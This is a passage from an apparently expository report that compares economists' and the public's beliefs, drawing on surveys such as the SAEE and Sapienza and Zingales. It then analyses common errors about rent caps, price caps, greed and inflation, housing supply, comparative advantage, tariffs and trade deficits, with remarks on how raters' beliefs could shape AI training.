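#### What the public would believe with an economist's training

Caplan then used the fitted equations to estimate how people would answer if they were economists. He set every characteristic in x to the public's median, so the equation described a person of ordinary income, schooling and politics. He calculated that person's average answer with E at 0 and then at 1. In the table, a score of 2 means everyone called something a major reason for the economy's troubles, and 0 means nobody thought it was a reason.

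| Reason | Public, actual | Economists, actual | Ordinary person, estimated | Same person as an economist, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people are on welfare | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 1.30 |
| Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.77 | 1.53 | 1.23 |
| The federal deficit is too big | 1.73 | 1.14 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 | 1.19 | 0.49 |

*Average severity ratings in the SAEE, and Caplan's estimates.*

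Controlling for economists' other characteristics removes more than half of the difference between economists and the public on welfare and taxes, but most of the difference on the deficit and immigration remains. Across all 18 reasons, the average difference falls from 0.70 to 0.48, so those characteristics account for roughly a third of it.

The last column describes a hypothetical person, because every economist in the sample had a doctorate and the typical member of the public did not. The model therefore estimates the effect of schooling mostly from non-economists. It assumes that each of seven steps, from grade school to postgraduate study, shifts beliefs by the same amount. If a doctorate in any subject shifts beliefs by more than one step, the model will attribute the excess to economics.

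Students who already think in terms of supply and demand are probably more likely to choose economics and stay in it, so γ partly reflects who becomes an economist as well as the effect of training. The SAEE questioned people only once, so its data cannot be used to separate these effects. Caplan's figures are better read as the views of an ordinary person who resembled economists in everything Caplan did not measure, including temperament and whatever drew them to the subject. Training alone would probably change people's views less than his figures suggest.

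The control for ideology is also limited. Respondents placed themselves between "very liberal" and "very conservative", but a moderate economist may have more faith in markets than a moderate nurse, and the SAEE had no question about faith in markets. Caplan's test makes self-interest an unlikely explanation for the disagreement and ordinary party politics a weak one, but a trust in markets shared by economists could still explain it.

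### Where the gap is widest

Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, measured trust in markets and compared economists' beliefs with the public's. They took 19 agree-or-disagree statements from what is now the Clark panel, which then had 41 members. The working rule for settled claims applies to these statements. Between December 2011 and December 2012, they added simplified versions to five waves of a telephone survey, each covering a representative sample of about 1,000 American households. They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" together. The gap between economists' and the public's beliefs averaged 35 points.

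| Claim | Public agree | Economists agree | Economists uncertain or no opinion | Gap | Working rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most students would be better off with school vouchers | 56% | 51% | 43% | 5 | Contested |
| The 2009 stimulus will prove worth its costs | 43% | 53% | 33% | 9 | Contested |
| The typical chief executive is paid more than the value they add | 67% | 39% | 52% | 27 | Contested |
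| A one-point rise in the top tax rate would raise revenue | 66% | 97% | 3% | 31 | Settled |
| Market factors explain most changes in gasoline prices | 54% | 92% | 8% | 38 | Settled |
| Very few investors can consistently predict a stock's daily moves | 55% | 100% | 0% | 45 | Settled |
| The stimulus made unemployment lower in 2010 | 46% | 92% | 3% | 46 | Settled |
| Americans are on average better off with NAFTA | 46% | 95% | 5% | 48 | Settled |
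| "Buy American" rules significantly raise factory employment | 76% | 11% | 31% | 64 | Contested |
| A carbon or gasoline tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 23% | 93% | 5% | 70 | Settled |

*Ten of the 19 statements that Sapienza and Zingales compared. Gaps come from unrounded shares.*

The claim about NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, easily meets the rule. The claim about "Buy American" rules for government purchases fails it despite a gap of 64 points. About 57% of the economists disagreed with that claim, or 83% of those who took a side, but 31% were uncertain or had no opinion, which is over the 25% limit. A developer who looked only at the size of the gap would rank this claim near the top and correct raters with more confidence than the panel had.

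Ten of the 19 claims pass the working rule. Their average gap is 46 points, compared with 23 points for the nine contested claims. Sapienza and Zingales found the same tendency in a regression, where the gap was about 4 points narrower for every 10 points more uncertainty among economists, though with only 19 questions the estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Some of this is arithmetic, because when economists are nearly unanimous, the share who agree is close to 0 or 100%, while the public's share is usually between 40 and 70%.

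Even where the gap between economists and the public is wide, more people may agree with the economists than disagree. On NAFTA, 46% of the public agreed with the economists, about 38% disagreed and the rest were unsure. More people agreed than disagreed with the economists on six of the ten settled claims. The exceptions were the carbon tax, the mortgage interest deduction, the 2008 bank bailouts, and whether the economy could be made sustainable without cutting Medicare and Medicaid or raising taxes on households earning less than $250,000. These four deserve developers' attention first, because a group of raters is likely to reward an error only when those who hold it outnumber those who reject it.

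To see whether politics and trust explained the gap, Sapienza and Zingales asked both groups how much they trusted the government and the market, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust in the market averaged 3.7 among economists and 2.6 among the public. Economists also trusted the government more and gave more liberal answers on economic policy. The researchers then limited the public sample to Democrats who rated their trust in the market at least 3, whose answers on trust and politics were close to the economists'. The average gap fell only from 35 to 30 points.

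The gaps on some questions changed much more than the average, as Sapienza and Zingales report in their online appendix. The gap on whether the stimulus had lowered unemployment shrank from 46 points to 18, and the gap on the bank bailouts from 31 to 9. Those questions were about government actions, so trust and party affected the answers. The gap on "Buy American" rules stayed at about 65 points, and the carbon tax gap fell only to 62. On school vouchers, the matched group was further from the economists than the public as a whole. Matching on politics therefore accounts for much of the gap on the stimulus and bailouts, but little of the gap on "Buy American" rules or the carbon tax.

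### Why a gap is not always a mistake

Some of the gap comes from wording. The economists' statement about eliminating the mortgage deduction specified that lower tax rates would return the added revenue and keep each income group's tax burden the same. The public was told only that "eliminating tax deductions on mortgages would lead to better financing decisions by individuals," so a homeowner could reject that statement and still accept the economists' version. On carbon, the public was asked about a tax on gasoline, while economists were asked about a tax on the carbon content of fuels.

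People may also not know what economists think. Sapienza and Zingales tested this by telling one wave of respondents that "nearly all economic experts agree" with a claim before asking about it, and comparing their answers with those of a wave that wasn't told. Agreement that a carbon tax is cheaper rose from 23 to 26%, which could be chance, and agreement on NAFTA rose from 46 to 51%. Agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55 to 43%, as fewer people said they were unsure and more rejected the claim.

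Telling people the experts' verdict did not change most minds in the experiment, but this does not show that people would resist the argument behind it. The public policy scholar Jeffrey Friedman had already drawn this distinction in *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He argued that people have to hear and understand an argument against a belief before they can take it into account, and that few inattentive voters ever do. A rater who compares two answers about NAFTA sees at least a short version of the argument, so the telephone experiment may understate how much a clear explanation could change that rater's mind.

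Many people already understood part of the case for a carbon tax over fuel economy standards, since 70% expected the standards to make cars more expensive. Sapienza and Zingales suspected that the disagreement was about an unstated assumption. Economists who call a carbon tax the cheaper policy probably assume that the government will return the revenue. Sapienza and Zingales asked people who favored standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to cut their other taxes to compensate, and only 17% said yes. Of those who said no, 51% did not trust the government to return the money, and 14% did not trust experts.

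Trust in the government also predicted support for the carbon tax among the public, but not among the economists. On this account, the public is judging the policy it expects to get. Someone who believes the revenue will be wasted can think the tax is expensive for drivers without misunderstanding the economics.

Distrust cannot be the whole explanation, though. The matched Democrats trusted the government slightly more than the economists did (an average of 3.2 against 3.0), yet only 31% of them thought the carbon tax was cheaper. General trust in government differs from trust in a promised rebate, but if distrust accounted for most of the gap, the gap should have narrowed by more than 8 points in this group.

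The two statements about the 2009 stimulus are better evidence that people read questions differently. Among the public, 46% agreed that the stimulus had made unemployment lower than it would otherwise have been, and 43% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among economists, the figures were 92% and 53%. Economists treated these as separate questions, since a program can create jobs and still cost too much. The public agreed with both statements at nearly the same rate, as if both were about whether the stimulus had been a good idea. So did the matched Democrats, at 74% and 72%.

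The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reports a related view from the economist David Henderson that people often don't distinguish economists' positive views (what is true) from their normative ones (what should be done). A respondent who disliked the stimulus may have heard the first statement as praise for it. A rater could mark down an answer about unemployment for the same reason, as in the rent case.

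Economists and the public may also disagree because they interpret averages differently. The NAFTA statement was about Americans "on average", which economists understand as total gains minus total losses. Sapienza and Zingales asked people who thought NAFTA had made the average citizen worse off why they thought so, and 20% said that they were personally worse off, while 16% said that the new jobs were all overseas. If a few firms make most of the gains and many workers share the losses, a majority could report harm while the average rises. But the gap between economists and the public was not reliably wider on questions that spelled out an average, so this explanation fits only some items.

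Sapienza and Zingales conclude that economists, unlike other people, answer literally and take the standard assumptions for granted. They warn against using panel votes as a policy tool. Zingales sat on the panel, and he and Sapienza think that panelists who vote under their own names may feel encouraged to give the answer the literature supports instead of the advice they would give a government.

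None of these tests showed that economists were wrong about the statements as written, so a user who asks whether the stimulus reduced unemployment should still get an answer to that question. But the tests do show that low agreement in a survey overstates how many people hold a false belief. Before counting a gap between economists and the public as an error, a developer should state the claim with its assumptions, such as "if the government returns the revenue", and check whether people still reject it.

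### How firmly people hold these views

Nordhaus and Rivers (2023), in *The People and the Experts*, put identically worded questions to 2,056 Americans from the polling company YouGov's online panel and to 36 of the 43 economists then on the Chicago panel. They chose simpler statements than Sapienza and Zingales had used, and scored each answer from −1 (complete disagreement with the expert view) to +1 (complete agreement), with 0 for "don't know".

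The economists and the public gave very different answers to several identically worded questions. Asked whether the long-run gains from free trade far outweigh its negative effects on domestic employment, the economists averaged 0.62 and the public −0.04. The economists also mostly rejected the claim that speculators drive large swings in oil prices, scoring 0.66 to the public's 0.08. The two groups were much closer on the rise in inequality over the past 50 years.

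A public average near zero on trade reflects a roughly even split, along with many people who have no view, rather than widespread protectionism. Nordhaus and Rivers say that on the eight factual and analytical questions in their index of economic knowledge, the public tended to be uninformed rather than substantially wrong. On average, a quarter of respondents answered "don't know". Only 38% could tell fiscal from monetary policy, and only 22% knew that bond prices fall when interest rates rise. Disputes over assumptions could not explain those two results, so some of the gap between economists and the public must come from lack of knowledge.

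The answers also changed when a statement was reversed. For each statement, half of the public sample saw the original and half saw the reversed version. On free trade, the average moved from 0.03 with the original to −0.11 with the reversed version, which fits the long-known tendency of people to agree with whatever they read. On the minimum wage, it moved in the opposite direction, by 0.26. Nordhaus and Rivers estimate that about 15% of respondents change their answer when the statement is reversed.

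The wording of a statement also affected economists' answers. Eighteen panelists saw the statement that differences in income primarily reflect skills and effort, and their average was −0.11, close to an even split. Sixteen others saw its exact negation and tended to reject it, which implied average support of 0.44 for the original. The groups were tiny, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. In 2019, 42% of the panel agreed that artificial intelligence would lead to much higher long-term unemployment, and 24% disagreed. In 2022, when the panelists saw a simplified statement, 16% agreed and 75% disagreed. The wording and the date both changed, so it isn't clear how much of the shift came from panelists changing their minds.

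In an earlier survey, Nordhaus and Rivers had asked the same people versions of some of these questions at least six times. A typical person's answers varied by about 0.33 on the scale, or two-thirds of the distance between "mostly agree" and "completely agree". This modest instability suggests that many people lean one way on economic questions without having a settled belief. Preference comparisons may be even less stable, because raters also respond to the tone and length of the two answers.

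Politics or ideology was among the strongest predictors of the public's answers to all 15 economic and scientific questions that Nordhaus and Rivers analysed, but years of schooling seldom was. Their method picked the best five of 30 variables for each question, and other methods picked somewhat different sets. Individual links, such as the one between trust in the census and belief in the big bang, therefore deserve little weight.

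About a decade after Sapienza and Zingales, the Economics Observatory published another comparison, using ten recent panel statements on subjects such as inflation and technology. It compared the American panel's answers with those of 100 people from the online survey site Prolific, 71% of them under 45. The average gap was 25 points, which isn't comparable with the earlier 35 because the statements differ and the shares leave out everyone without an opinion.

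Among people with an opinion, 80% of the public and 7% of the economists thought a law against excessive prices during market shocks would serve the American economy well, while 66% and 12% thought dominant corporations using their market power were a significant factor in high inflation. Only about 40 members of the public had an opinion on the first statement, so the margin of error is roughly 12 points either way, far smaller than the 73-point gap. On the statement about securing reliable supplies of semiconductors, 95% of the public and all the economists agreed. That result is an exception to the earlier pattern, in which the public was furthest from economists where economists were most united.

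People who rated their own knowledge of economics at seven or more out of ten were no closer to the economists than the whole sample was. Raters who describe themselves as knowledgeable may therefore be no less likely than other raters to reward economic errors. However, that group was only about a third of the 100 people surveyed, so the study could have missed a real difference.

### Whether lay errors are biases

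Stephen Bennett and Jeffrey Friedman denied that the SAEE was evidence of public error at all. They saw it as a single 1996 poll in which the public's answers differed from those economists tend to give. In *Reply to My Critics* (2008), Caplan accepted that disagreement is not irrefutable proof of error, but argued that wide disagreement between lay people and experts must count as some evidence, and that by his critics' standard almost nothing could. He had followed the usual practice in psychology, where researchers identify errors of judgment by comparing people's answers with an accepted fact or an expert consensus.

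Caplan's defence works for claims that economists have studied closely and agree on. It works less well for some of the SAEE's questions. Whether something is a "major" or a "minor" reason for the economy's troubles depends partly on what a person expects of an economy, so people can differ from the economists' average without making a claim that evidence could refute. The first report on the survey also noted that people's own economic experiences led them to beliefs that differed from official statistics, and someone whose pay has fallen is not mistaken about their own pay.

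Robin Hanson, Caplan's colleague at George Mason, accepted that the public was wrong but questioned the word "bias". In his Overcoming Bias post *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?*, he defines an error as an estimate that differs from the truth and a bias as an error that a person could avoid with little effort. If people are wrong mainly because they never learned any economics, he would call the four families "correlated errors".

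Hanson nevertheless leaned toward bias as the explanation. His students readily believed strange claims about physics, but they came to economics with firm, mistaken ideas and resisted correction. He thought people might want to believe certain things about society. Thinking that foreigners are out to harm the country, for example, makes a person look loyal. He offers this as one plausible theory, supported only by observation. One of his examples is also outdated. He complains that reporters look for a contrary quote when economists say a minimum wage raises unemployment, but economists are now divided on that.

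Caplan and Friedman disagreed on the same point. Caplan held that basic truths, such as the mutual benefit of trade, are obvious to any normal adult who considers them calmly, and that people who know no economics should have no opinion. The later surveys support part of each view. A quarter of the YouGov answers were "don't know", so many people do abstain, but most of the public in 2011–12 took a side on carbon taxes, and the experts' view hardly changed their opinions.

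Raters push a model in the same direction whether their errors come from ignorance or wishful thinking, but the cause affects the remedy. A rater who has never seen the argument for a carbon tax may change an answer after reading one good paragraph, while a rater who has a reason to reject the argument probably won't.

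## Common errors about prices, profits and trade

Two of Caplan's four families of bias, anti-market and anti-foreign, cover most popular mistakes about prices, profits and trade. In *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters*, Caplan (2007) traces much of anti-market bias to a habit of treating payments as gifts. Someone who sees profit as a gift to the rich will expect a limit on profits to do no harm, whereas economists see profit as the reason firms cut costs and make things people want. To illustrate anti-foreign bias, Caplan notes that nobody worries about California's trade balance with Nevada, but many people worry about the balance with Mexico.

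The 1996 *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy* (SAEE), by the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University, shows large gaps of both kinds between the public's answers and economists'.

| Belief | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| *Anti-market* | | |
| Oil companies' pursuit of profit, more than supply and demand, raised gasoline prices | 73% | 8% |
| Excessive executive pay is a major reason the economy is not doing better | 69% | 12% |
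| Excessive business profits are a major reason | 46% | 4% |
| *Anti-foreign* | | |
| Companies sending jobs overseas are a major reason | 68% | 6% |
| Excessive spending on foreign aid is a major reason | 66% | 1% |
| Trade agreements have cost American jobs | 54% | 5% |

*Share of each group holding the belief in 1996.*

The public was less hostile to trade than the last row suggests, since 55% of the same respondents called trade agreements good for the economy and 28% called them bad. *Voter rationality and democratic government* (2008), a critique of Caplan, argues that the biases he describes disappear if the test is whether voters oppose harmful policies, instead of whether they oppose them more than economists do. The same test matters for training, because raters reward an error only when more of them hold it than reject it.

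### Rent caps

The popular belief is that a rent cap makes housing cheaper for everyone. Most polls on rent caps measure support for them, which is a policy preference and can't be an error. The Providence City Council's *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Rent Stabilization in Providence* (2026) reports a poll in which 74% of likely Democratic voters favored limiting annual rent increases to 4%. Davis Vanguard's *New Survey Reveals Broad Bipartisan Support for Rent Stabilization* (2025) reports a survey of nearly 5,000 New York adults that found 81% support in rural areas and 89% in suburbs.

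*The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025) provides better evidence of a factual belief. In its three surveys of urban and suburban Americans, large majorities in both parties supported price controls and expected them to do more for affordability than allowing more homes.

A small example shows why economists doubt this. Suppose that at a monthly rent of R dollars, households in a city want to rent 200 − R/10 homes and landlords offer R/10. At a rent of $1,000, both numbers are 100. If the city caps rent at $800, households want 120 homes, but landlords offer only 80, 20 fewer than before. The 80 households that find a home each save $200 a month, and the other 40 find none.

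Whether tenants gain as a group depends on who gets the 80 homes. A household's surplus is the most it would pay minus the rent it does pay. Without the cap, the 100 tenants have a total surplus of 50,000 a month. If the 80 homes go to the households that value them most, the total rises to 64,000. If the homes are allocated at random among the 120 households seeking one, which would pay 1,400 on average, the total is 80 × (1,400 − 800) = 48,000, slightly less than without the cap. Landlords lose 18,000 either way. So a cap can help tenants overall, though never all of them, and the benefit shrinks when homes go to whoever arrives first or knows the landlord.

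Few landlords can sell or convert a building within weeks. If all 100 homes stay on the market at first, every sitting tenant saves 200 and nobody loses a home, although 20 more households are looking. The popular belief is therefore right about sitting tenants, and it is closer to the truth in the first year than in the tenth. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian studied an expansion of rent control in San Francisco. In *Why Do People Demand Rent Control*, Müller summarized their findings for German survey respondents, saying that the policy cut the supply of rental housing by about 15% and "likely drove up market rents in the long-run."

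In 2012 the Clark panel voted on whether limits on rent increases, as in New York and San Francisco, had improved "the amount and quality of broadly affordable rental housing" over three decades. AEI (2026), a free-market think tank's brief against rent control, reprints the wording. Eighty-one percent of the panel disagreed and 2% agreed, so about 98% of those who took a side disagreed, and at most 17% were uncertain. The claim that caps make housing cheaper for everyone is stronger than the one the panel rejected, so judging it false easily meets the working rule.

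The economist J. W. Mason disputes how much harm caps do. In *At Vox, a Conversation on Rent Control*, he argues that places that regulate rents usually already have severe limits on building. Where building is easy, competition keeps rents close to the cost of providing a home, and a cap below that cost stops construction. Where land and permits are scarce, rents can be far above that cost, so a moderate cap may reduce landlords' gains from scarcity without stopping much building. *Rent Control Is Fine, Actually*, an opinion article in Current Affairs, adds that in some of the studies Mason cites, controlled homes became owner-occupied or moved into exempt categories, and the total number of homes did not fall. In the example, the 20 missing homes may still house people who are not tenants. An accurate answer should therefore say that caps tend to reduce *rental* housing.

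The design of a cap matters as well, so a model that tells users every rent cap destroys housing would be making the opposite error. A Massachusetts proposal for 2026 would have limited annual rent increases to at most 5% and exempted new buildings for ten years. In CBS News' *Rent control proposal could cost Massachusetts billions in lost property taxes*, a business journalist said that construction had slowed in cities with very strict caps and partly recovered when they exempted new buildings. The state's highest court struck the proposal from the ballot (National Law Review, *SJC Rules Rent Control Ballot Initiative Unconstitutional*, 2026).

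The Providence figures come from Democratic voters, but Republicans also support rent control in large numbers. Massachusetts voters nevertheless banned it statewide in a 1994 referendum. A writer on Econlib, a free-market economics site, takes this as a reason to distrust polls on policy, since people often respond to whether something "sounds bad". Voters in a referendum campaign see arguments from both sides, as do raters comparing two written answers, so raters may support rent caps less than the polls suggest.

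### Price caps in a shortage

Many people also think price caps help buyers when goods are scarce. The widest gap between economists and the public in the Economics Observatory comparison was over a law against excessive prices during market shocks, which most of the public favored. A column by Caplan on Econlib reports that, in earlier responses to the General Social Survey, people who thought the government was responsible for keeping prices under control outnumbered those who disagreed by more than two to one.

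After a storm, the price of bottled water or a generator determines who gets the units already in the shops and gives sellers elsewhere a reason to truck more into the damaged area. Under a price cap, queues or favors determine who gets the existing units, sellers have less reason to bring more, and the first people in the queue have more reason to buy more than they need. The cap helps buyers who find the product at the capped price and hurts those who find an empty shelf.

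On the night of the storm, when no truck can arrive at any price, a price cap moves money from sellers to buyers without reducing supply. If shops also limit each customer to one case of water, poorer households may get more than they would at the market price, because what people will pay depends on their income as well as their need. A cap can also help buyers who face a single seller. A monopolist holds back sales to keep the price high, so a cap somewhat below the monopoly price, but still above the seller's costs, can lead it to sell more.

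The claim that price caps relieve a shortage meets the first half of the working rule for an error, since 93% of the economists with an opinion rejected the law. The second half can't be checked because the comparison left out panelists who were uncertain. The statement was also about whether the law would "serve the American economy well", which is partly a value judgment. Until there is a better-worded vote, developers can safely correct only the narrow claim that a price cap brings more goods to market.

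General Social Survey evidence suggests that this error is more common on the left, but politicians on the right also propose price caps. In January 2026 President Trump called for a one-year 10% cap on credit card interest, and Senator Bernie Sanders had already sponsored a bill for a similar limit. Interest is the price of a loan, so a cap set too low leads lenders to refuse riskier borrowers, who are often the people the cap was meant to help.

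### Greed and rising prices

When prices jump, many people conclude that firms have become greedier. In YouGov's *Housing* (2026), a January 2026 survey of Americans, 41% said that developers' profit motives had contributed "a great deal" to housing costs, compared with 32% for the amount of housing available. A month earlier, in YouGov's *Americans agree housing is not affordable* (2025), 47% called developers maximizing profits a very important cause, compared with 27% for zoning restrictions.

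Economists object that greed hardly changes from year to year, so it can't explain why prices rise in one year and fall in the next. In *Straight Talk about Economic Illiteracy*, Caplan applies this to the gasoline question. He expects oil companies to want as much profit as they can get every year. If one raised its price when fuel was plentiful, an equally greedy rival would charge less and take its customers. When fuel is short, rivals have no spare fuel to sell, so all of them can charge more. In his magazine essay, Caplan says the public pictures businesses setting prices as "monopolists of variable altruism".

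Shortages raise profits as well as prices, so people who notice record profits in a year of rising prices are usually right about the profits. The error is to treat those profits as the cause of the higher prices. Suppose a refinery spends $2.50 to make a gallon of fuel and sells it for $2.70. A fire closes a competitor, and buyers bid the price up to $3.40. The refinery's margin rises from $0.20 to $0.90, although its owners are no greedier than before.

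Caplan admits one exception, a cartel, in which firms agree to raise prices together. He thinks cartels are rare because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others. Economists who study market power worry about it more, but they distinguish high prices from rising ones. Weak competition can keep prices high for years, but it makes them rise only while competition is weakening or when a shock gives firms a new opportunity to raise them.

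The inflation of 2021 tested that distinction. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City estimated in 2023 that growth in markups, the gap between firms' prices and their costs, could account for more than half of that year's inflation. They did not think firms had gained monopoly power, because the pattern across industries fitted better with firms raising prices early in expectation of higher costs. Isabella Weber and Evan Wasner, by contrast, argued that when costs jump across a whole industry, firms can raise prices without fear that rivals will undercut them, which gives corporate pricing a larger role in inflation.

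Whether blaming greed for higher prices is a settled error depends on the wording. It is one for gasoline prices, given the panel vote that Sapienza and Zingales used. Few economists with an opinion blamed dominant firms' market power for recent high inflation, but the published comparison again leaves out the share who were uncertain. The research on markups is also too mixed for a model to deny that profits played any part. A model can safely correct the claim that "companies raised prices because they became greedier", but not the claim that "wider margins were part of the rise in prices in 2021".

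Democrats and liberals are more likely to blame business, though not on every subject. In YouGov's December 2025 poll, the parties differed by no more than 10 points on every cause of housing costs except immigration, which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats called important. Voters may also prefer to blame politicians when they can. In an October 2026 UMass Amherst/WCVB poll, 55% of Massachusetts voters named President Trump as most to blame for rising prices and 12% named large corporations, as reported in Banker & Tradesman's *Latest Poll Shows Continued Support for Starter Home Ballot Question*.

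### New building and rents

Surveys suggest that people who reason well about other markets often misjudge the effects of housing supply. Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija (2024), in *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing*, found that only 30 to 40% of urban and suburban voters thought that a larger supply of homes would lower prices. In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can housing policy overcome lousy folk economic thinking?*, Elmendorf said that respondents were asked what would happen to existing homes' prices and rents if a region's stock of new houses grew by 10%. About 40% said they would go up, 30% said they would go down and 30% expected no change.

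About half or more of the people surveyed gave the economists' answer to similar questions on free trade agreements, a better fertilizer and a program that trains plumbers. On whether a shortage of new cars raises the price of used ones, 85% gave the economists' answer. The researchers asked that question between 2022 and 2024, just after a shortage had raised used car prices, so people may have remembered the news instead of reasoning from supply and demand.

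The researchers worried that their housing question was harder than their questions about cars and grain, because in the first survey it asked people to imagine what a home would be worth in five years with and without new construction. The *Online Appendix for "The Folk Economics of Housing"* (2025) describes later surveys that randomly varied the wording, down to a "super-simple" version that matched the car and grain questions, and also varied whether technology or a change in the law had caused the construction. Respondents' doubts about supply persisted.

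The answers were also unstable. About a third of the first survey's respondents happened to take the second as well, and many changed their answers on housing, more than on other economic questions. Few people felt confident in their predictions, which barely correlated with anything the researchers thought might explain them. The researchers concluded that doubt about supply is closer to having no real opinion than to a conviction. People who blame developers and landlords, however, tend to give the same answer months later. A rater's choice between two answers on housing supply may therefore depend more on whether an answer mentions developers' profits than on what it predicts for rents.

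Economists argue that new buildings, even expensive ones, help lower rents because most of the people who move in leave another home in the same region, which somebody else then moves into. Researchers have traced these chains of moves through address records, and Elmendorf says that within about five moves they reach homes in middle-income neighborhoods and, to a substantial degree, lower-income ones. Austin, Texas, is a recent example. *The Austin Experience* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports that rents in buildings there with 50 or more apartments fell 7% between 2023 and 2024, the largest fall in any big metropolitan area, while the city's population was still growing. Austin alone can't prove that new building lowers rents, since rents also depend on incomes and on how many people want to move there, but its growing population makes weak demand a less likely explanation.

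The popular belief about new housing is closer to the truth for a single street. Renters can easily choose another neighborhood, so a few dozen new apartments will hardly change rents nearby, and may raise them if shops and a better park come with the apartments. Developers also build where prices are rising, because building is profitable there, so people who see the construction can easily conclude that it caused the rise.

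None of the panel votes or AEA propositions discussed so far covers this question, so the classification rests on research. The claim that a large addition to a metropolitan region's housing supply leaves rents no lower than they would otherwise be is an error that an AI developer can treat as settled. The same claim about a block or a neighborhood is contested. The error isn't specific to either political party, and homeowners and renters have similar views on most building policies. It also doesn't necessarily turn people against building. In the October poll, 65 percent of the Massachusetts voters said they would definitely or probably vote to reduce minimum lot sizes.

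Misunderstanding is also unusually easy to correct here. Elmendorf and his coauthors showed some people a short animated video about chains of moves, and it changed their beliefs and policy support roughly three times as much as typical political messages do. They did not test the video against an opposing message about developers' profits, which a real debate would include.

### Why trade pays even when one country is better at everything

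Most errors about trade come from assuming that one country's gain must be another's loss. The main argument against this is *comparative advantage*. A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to produce it than other countries do, even if another country makes everything with less labor.

Suppose workers at home need 1 hour to produce a unit of wheat and 2 hours to produce a unit of cloth, while workers abroad need 6 hours for wheat and 3 for cloth. Workers at home are more productive in both goods. But the 2 hours they spend on a unit of cloth could have produced 2 units of wheat, while the 3 hours spent abroad could have produced only half a unit. If one unit of cloth is made abroad instead of at home, the home country can grow 2 more units of wheat and the foreign country grows half a unit less. The world has the same amount of cloth and 1.5 more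 units of wheat.

The price determines how the countries share that gain. If a unit of cloth trades for one unit of wheat, the home country gives up 1 unit of wheat to get cloth that it would have given up 2 units to make, so it gains 1. Foreigners give up half a unit of wheat to make the cloth and receive 1, so they gain half. Any price between half a unit and 2 units of wheat per unit of cloth leaves both countries better off.

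The example also shows why a low-wage country need not take over every industry. At that price, a foreign worker earns a third of a unit of wheat per hour, against 1 unit at home. Yet foreign wheat would still cost twice as much as home wheat, because it takes six times as long to grow. Foreign workers are also better off than before, when they earned only a sixth of a unit per hour growing wheat.

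The arithmetic assumes that the home country's former cloth workers can grow wheat. If they can't, or if their town has no wheat farms, the country gains but they lose. An honest answer can therefore include both the settled claim about average gains and the contested one about the China import shock. The general case for trade meets the working rule by a wide margin in the AEA surveys.

### Who pays a tariff

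A tariff is a tax on imports, and the importer pays it to its own government. President Trump has said many times that foreign countries pay for his tariffs. That could be true in effect if foreign sellers cut their prices enough to offset the tax. Economists measure this with *pass-through*, the share of a tariff that is added to the price buyers in the importing country pay. If a good sells for 100 before a 10% tariff, full pass-through means the exporter still charges 100 and the importer pays 110 including the tax.

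To estimate how much of a tariff Americans pay, researchers compare prices before tax for goods whose tariffs rose with those for goods whose tariffs didn't. *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates that Americans bore about 94% of the cost from January to August 2025, 92% in September and October, and 86% in November. The November figure means that a 10% tariff led foreign sellers to cut their prices by about 1.4%. The Kiel Institute, a German research center, put the American share at about 96%. Both estimates cover imports in 2025. The share may be different for later imports because the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs in February 2026 and the government replaced some of them.

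These figures measure what importers pay, not what shoppers pay. An importer can accept a lower profit, and the retail price of a shirt also covers rent, wages and transport, which the tariff doesn't apply to. Alberto Cavallo and colleagues, who tracked prices at large American retailers in 2025, estimated that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tariff rate had reached shelf prices. The evidence therefore supports saying that Americans pay nearly all of the tariff, but not that shoppers pay all of it at the till.

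In 2025 polls by the AP-NORC Center, most Americans expected the new tariffs to raise consumer prices. A representative group of raters would probably reward the correct answer, even though the mistaken idea that tariffs cost Americans nothing has a powerful advocate. Republicans support the tariffs far more than Democrats do, so a heavily Republican group might rate answers differently.

In theory, foreigners can pay part of a tariff. If the importing country buys a large share of the world's output and sellers can't find other buyers, they may cut their prices. This seems to have happened with steel, where Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that foreign steelmakers eventually absorbed about half of the 2018 tariffs. Exporters are also hurt when Americans buy less from them, even if they pay none of the tax. For broad tariffs like those of 2025, the research is consistent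 enough to treat "foreigners pay most of the tariff" as a settled error, though none of the votes described so far was directly about it.

### Trade deficits

A country runs a trade deficit when it imports more than it exports, and people often describe the difference as money lost. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 46% of Americans thought China benefited more than the United States from trade between them, and about 10% thought the United States benefited more. People can believe China benefits more without thinking of the deficit, but the belief fits the same idea of trade as a contest.

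The word "loss" misdescribes the accounts. If Americans buy 500 of foreign goods and sell 400, foreigners are left with 100 in dollars, which they use to buy American shares, bonds, land or factories. In national accounts,

exports − imports = saving − investment

with government saving included. A country that invests more than it saves must bring in the difference from abroad, and its trade balance is then negative. This is why a tariff on one country's goods tends to move the deficit around without shrinking it much, unless it also changes how much Americans save or invest. The total American deficit was about 900 billion dollars in both 2024 and 2025, despite the steepest rise in tariffs for decades.

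Trade balances with single countries mean even less, since a person can run a permanent deficit with a grocery store and a surplus with an employer. Public worry also doesn't follow the size of the deficit. Caplan points out that the American deficit with Canada was larger than the one with Mexico every year from 1985 to 2004, though trade with Mexico caused far more alarm.

Worries about trade deficits still have some basis. A country that runs a deficit sells assets to foreigners, who then receive the future profits and interest. That is a good bargain if the money builds productive factories, but less so if it pays for a few years of extra consumption. In a deep recession, spending on imports may also leave domestic workers without jobs they would otherwise have had. And a country that depends on foreign lenders can face a crisis if they suddenly stop lending.

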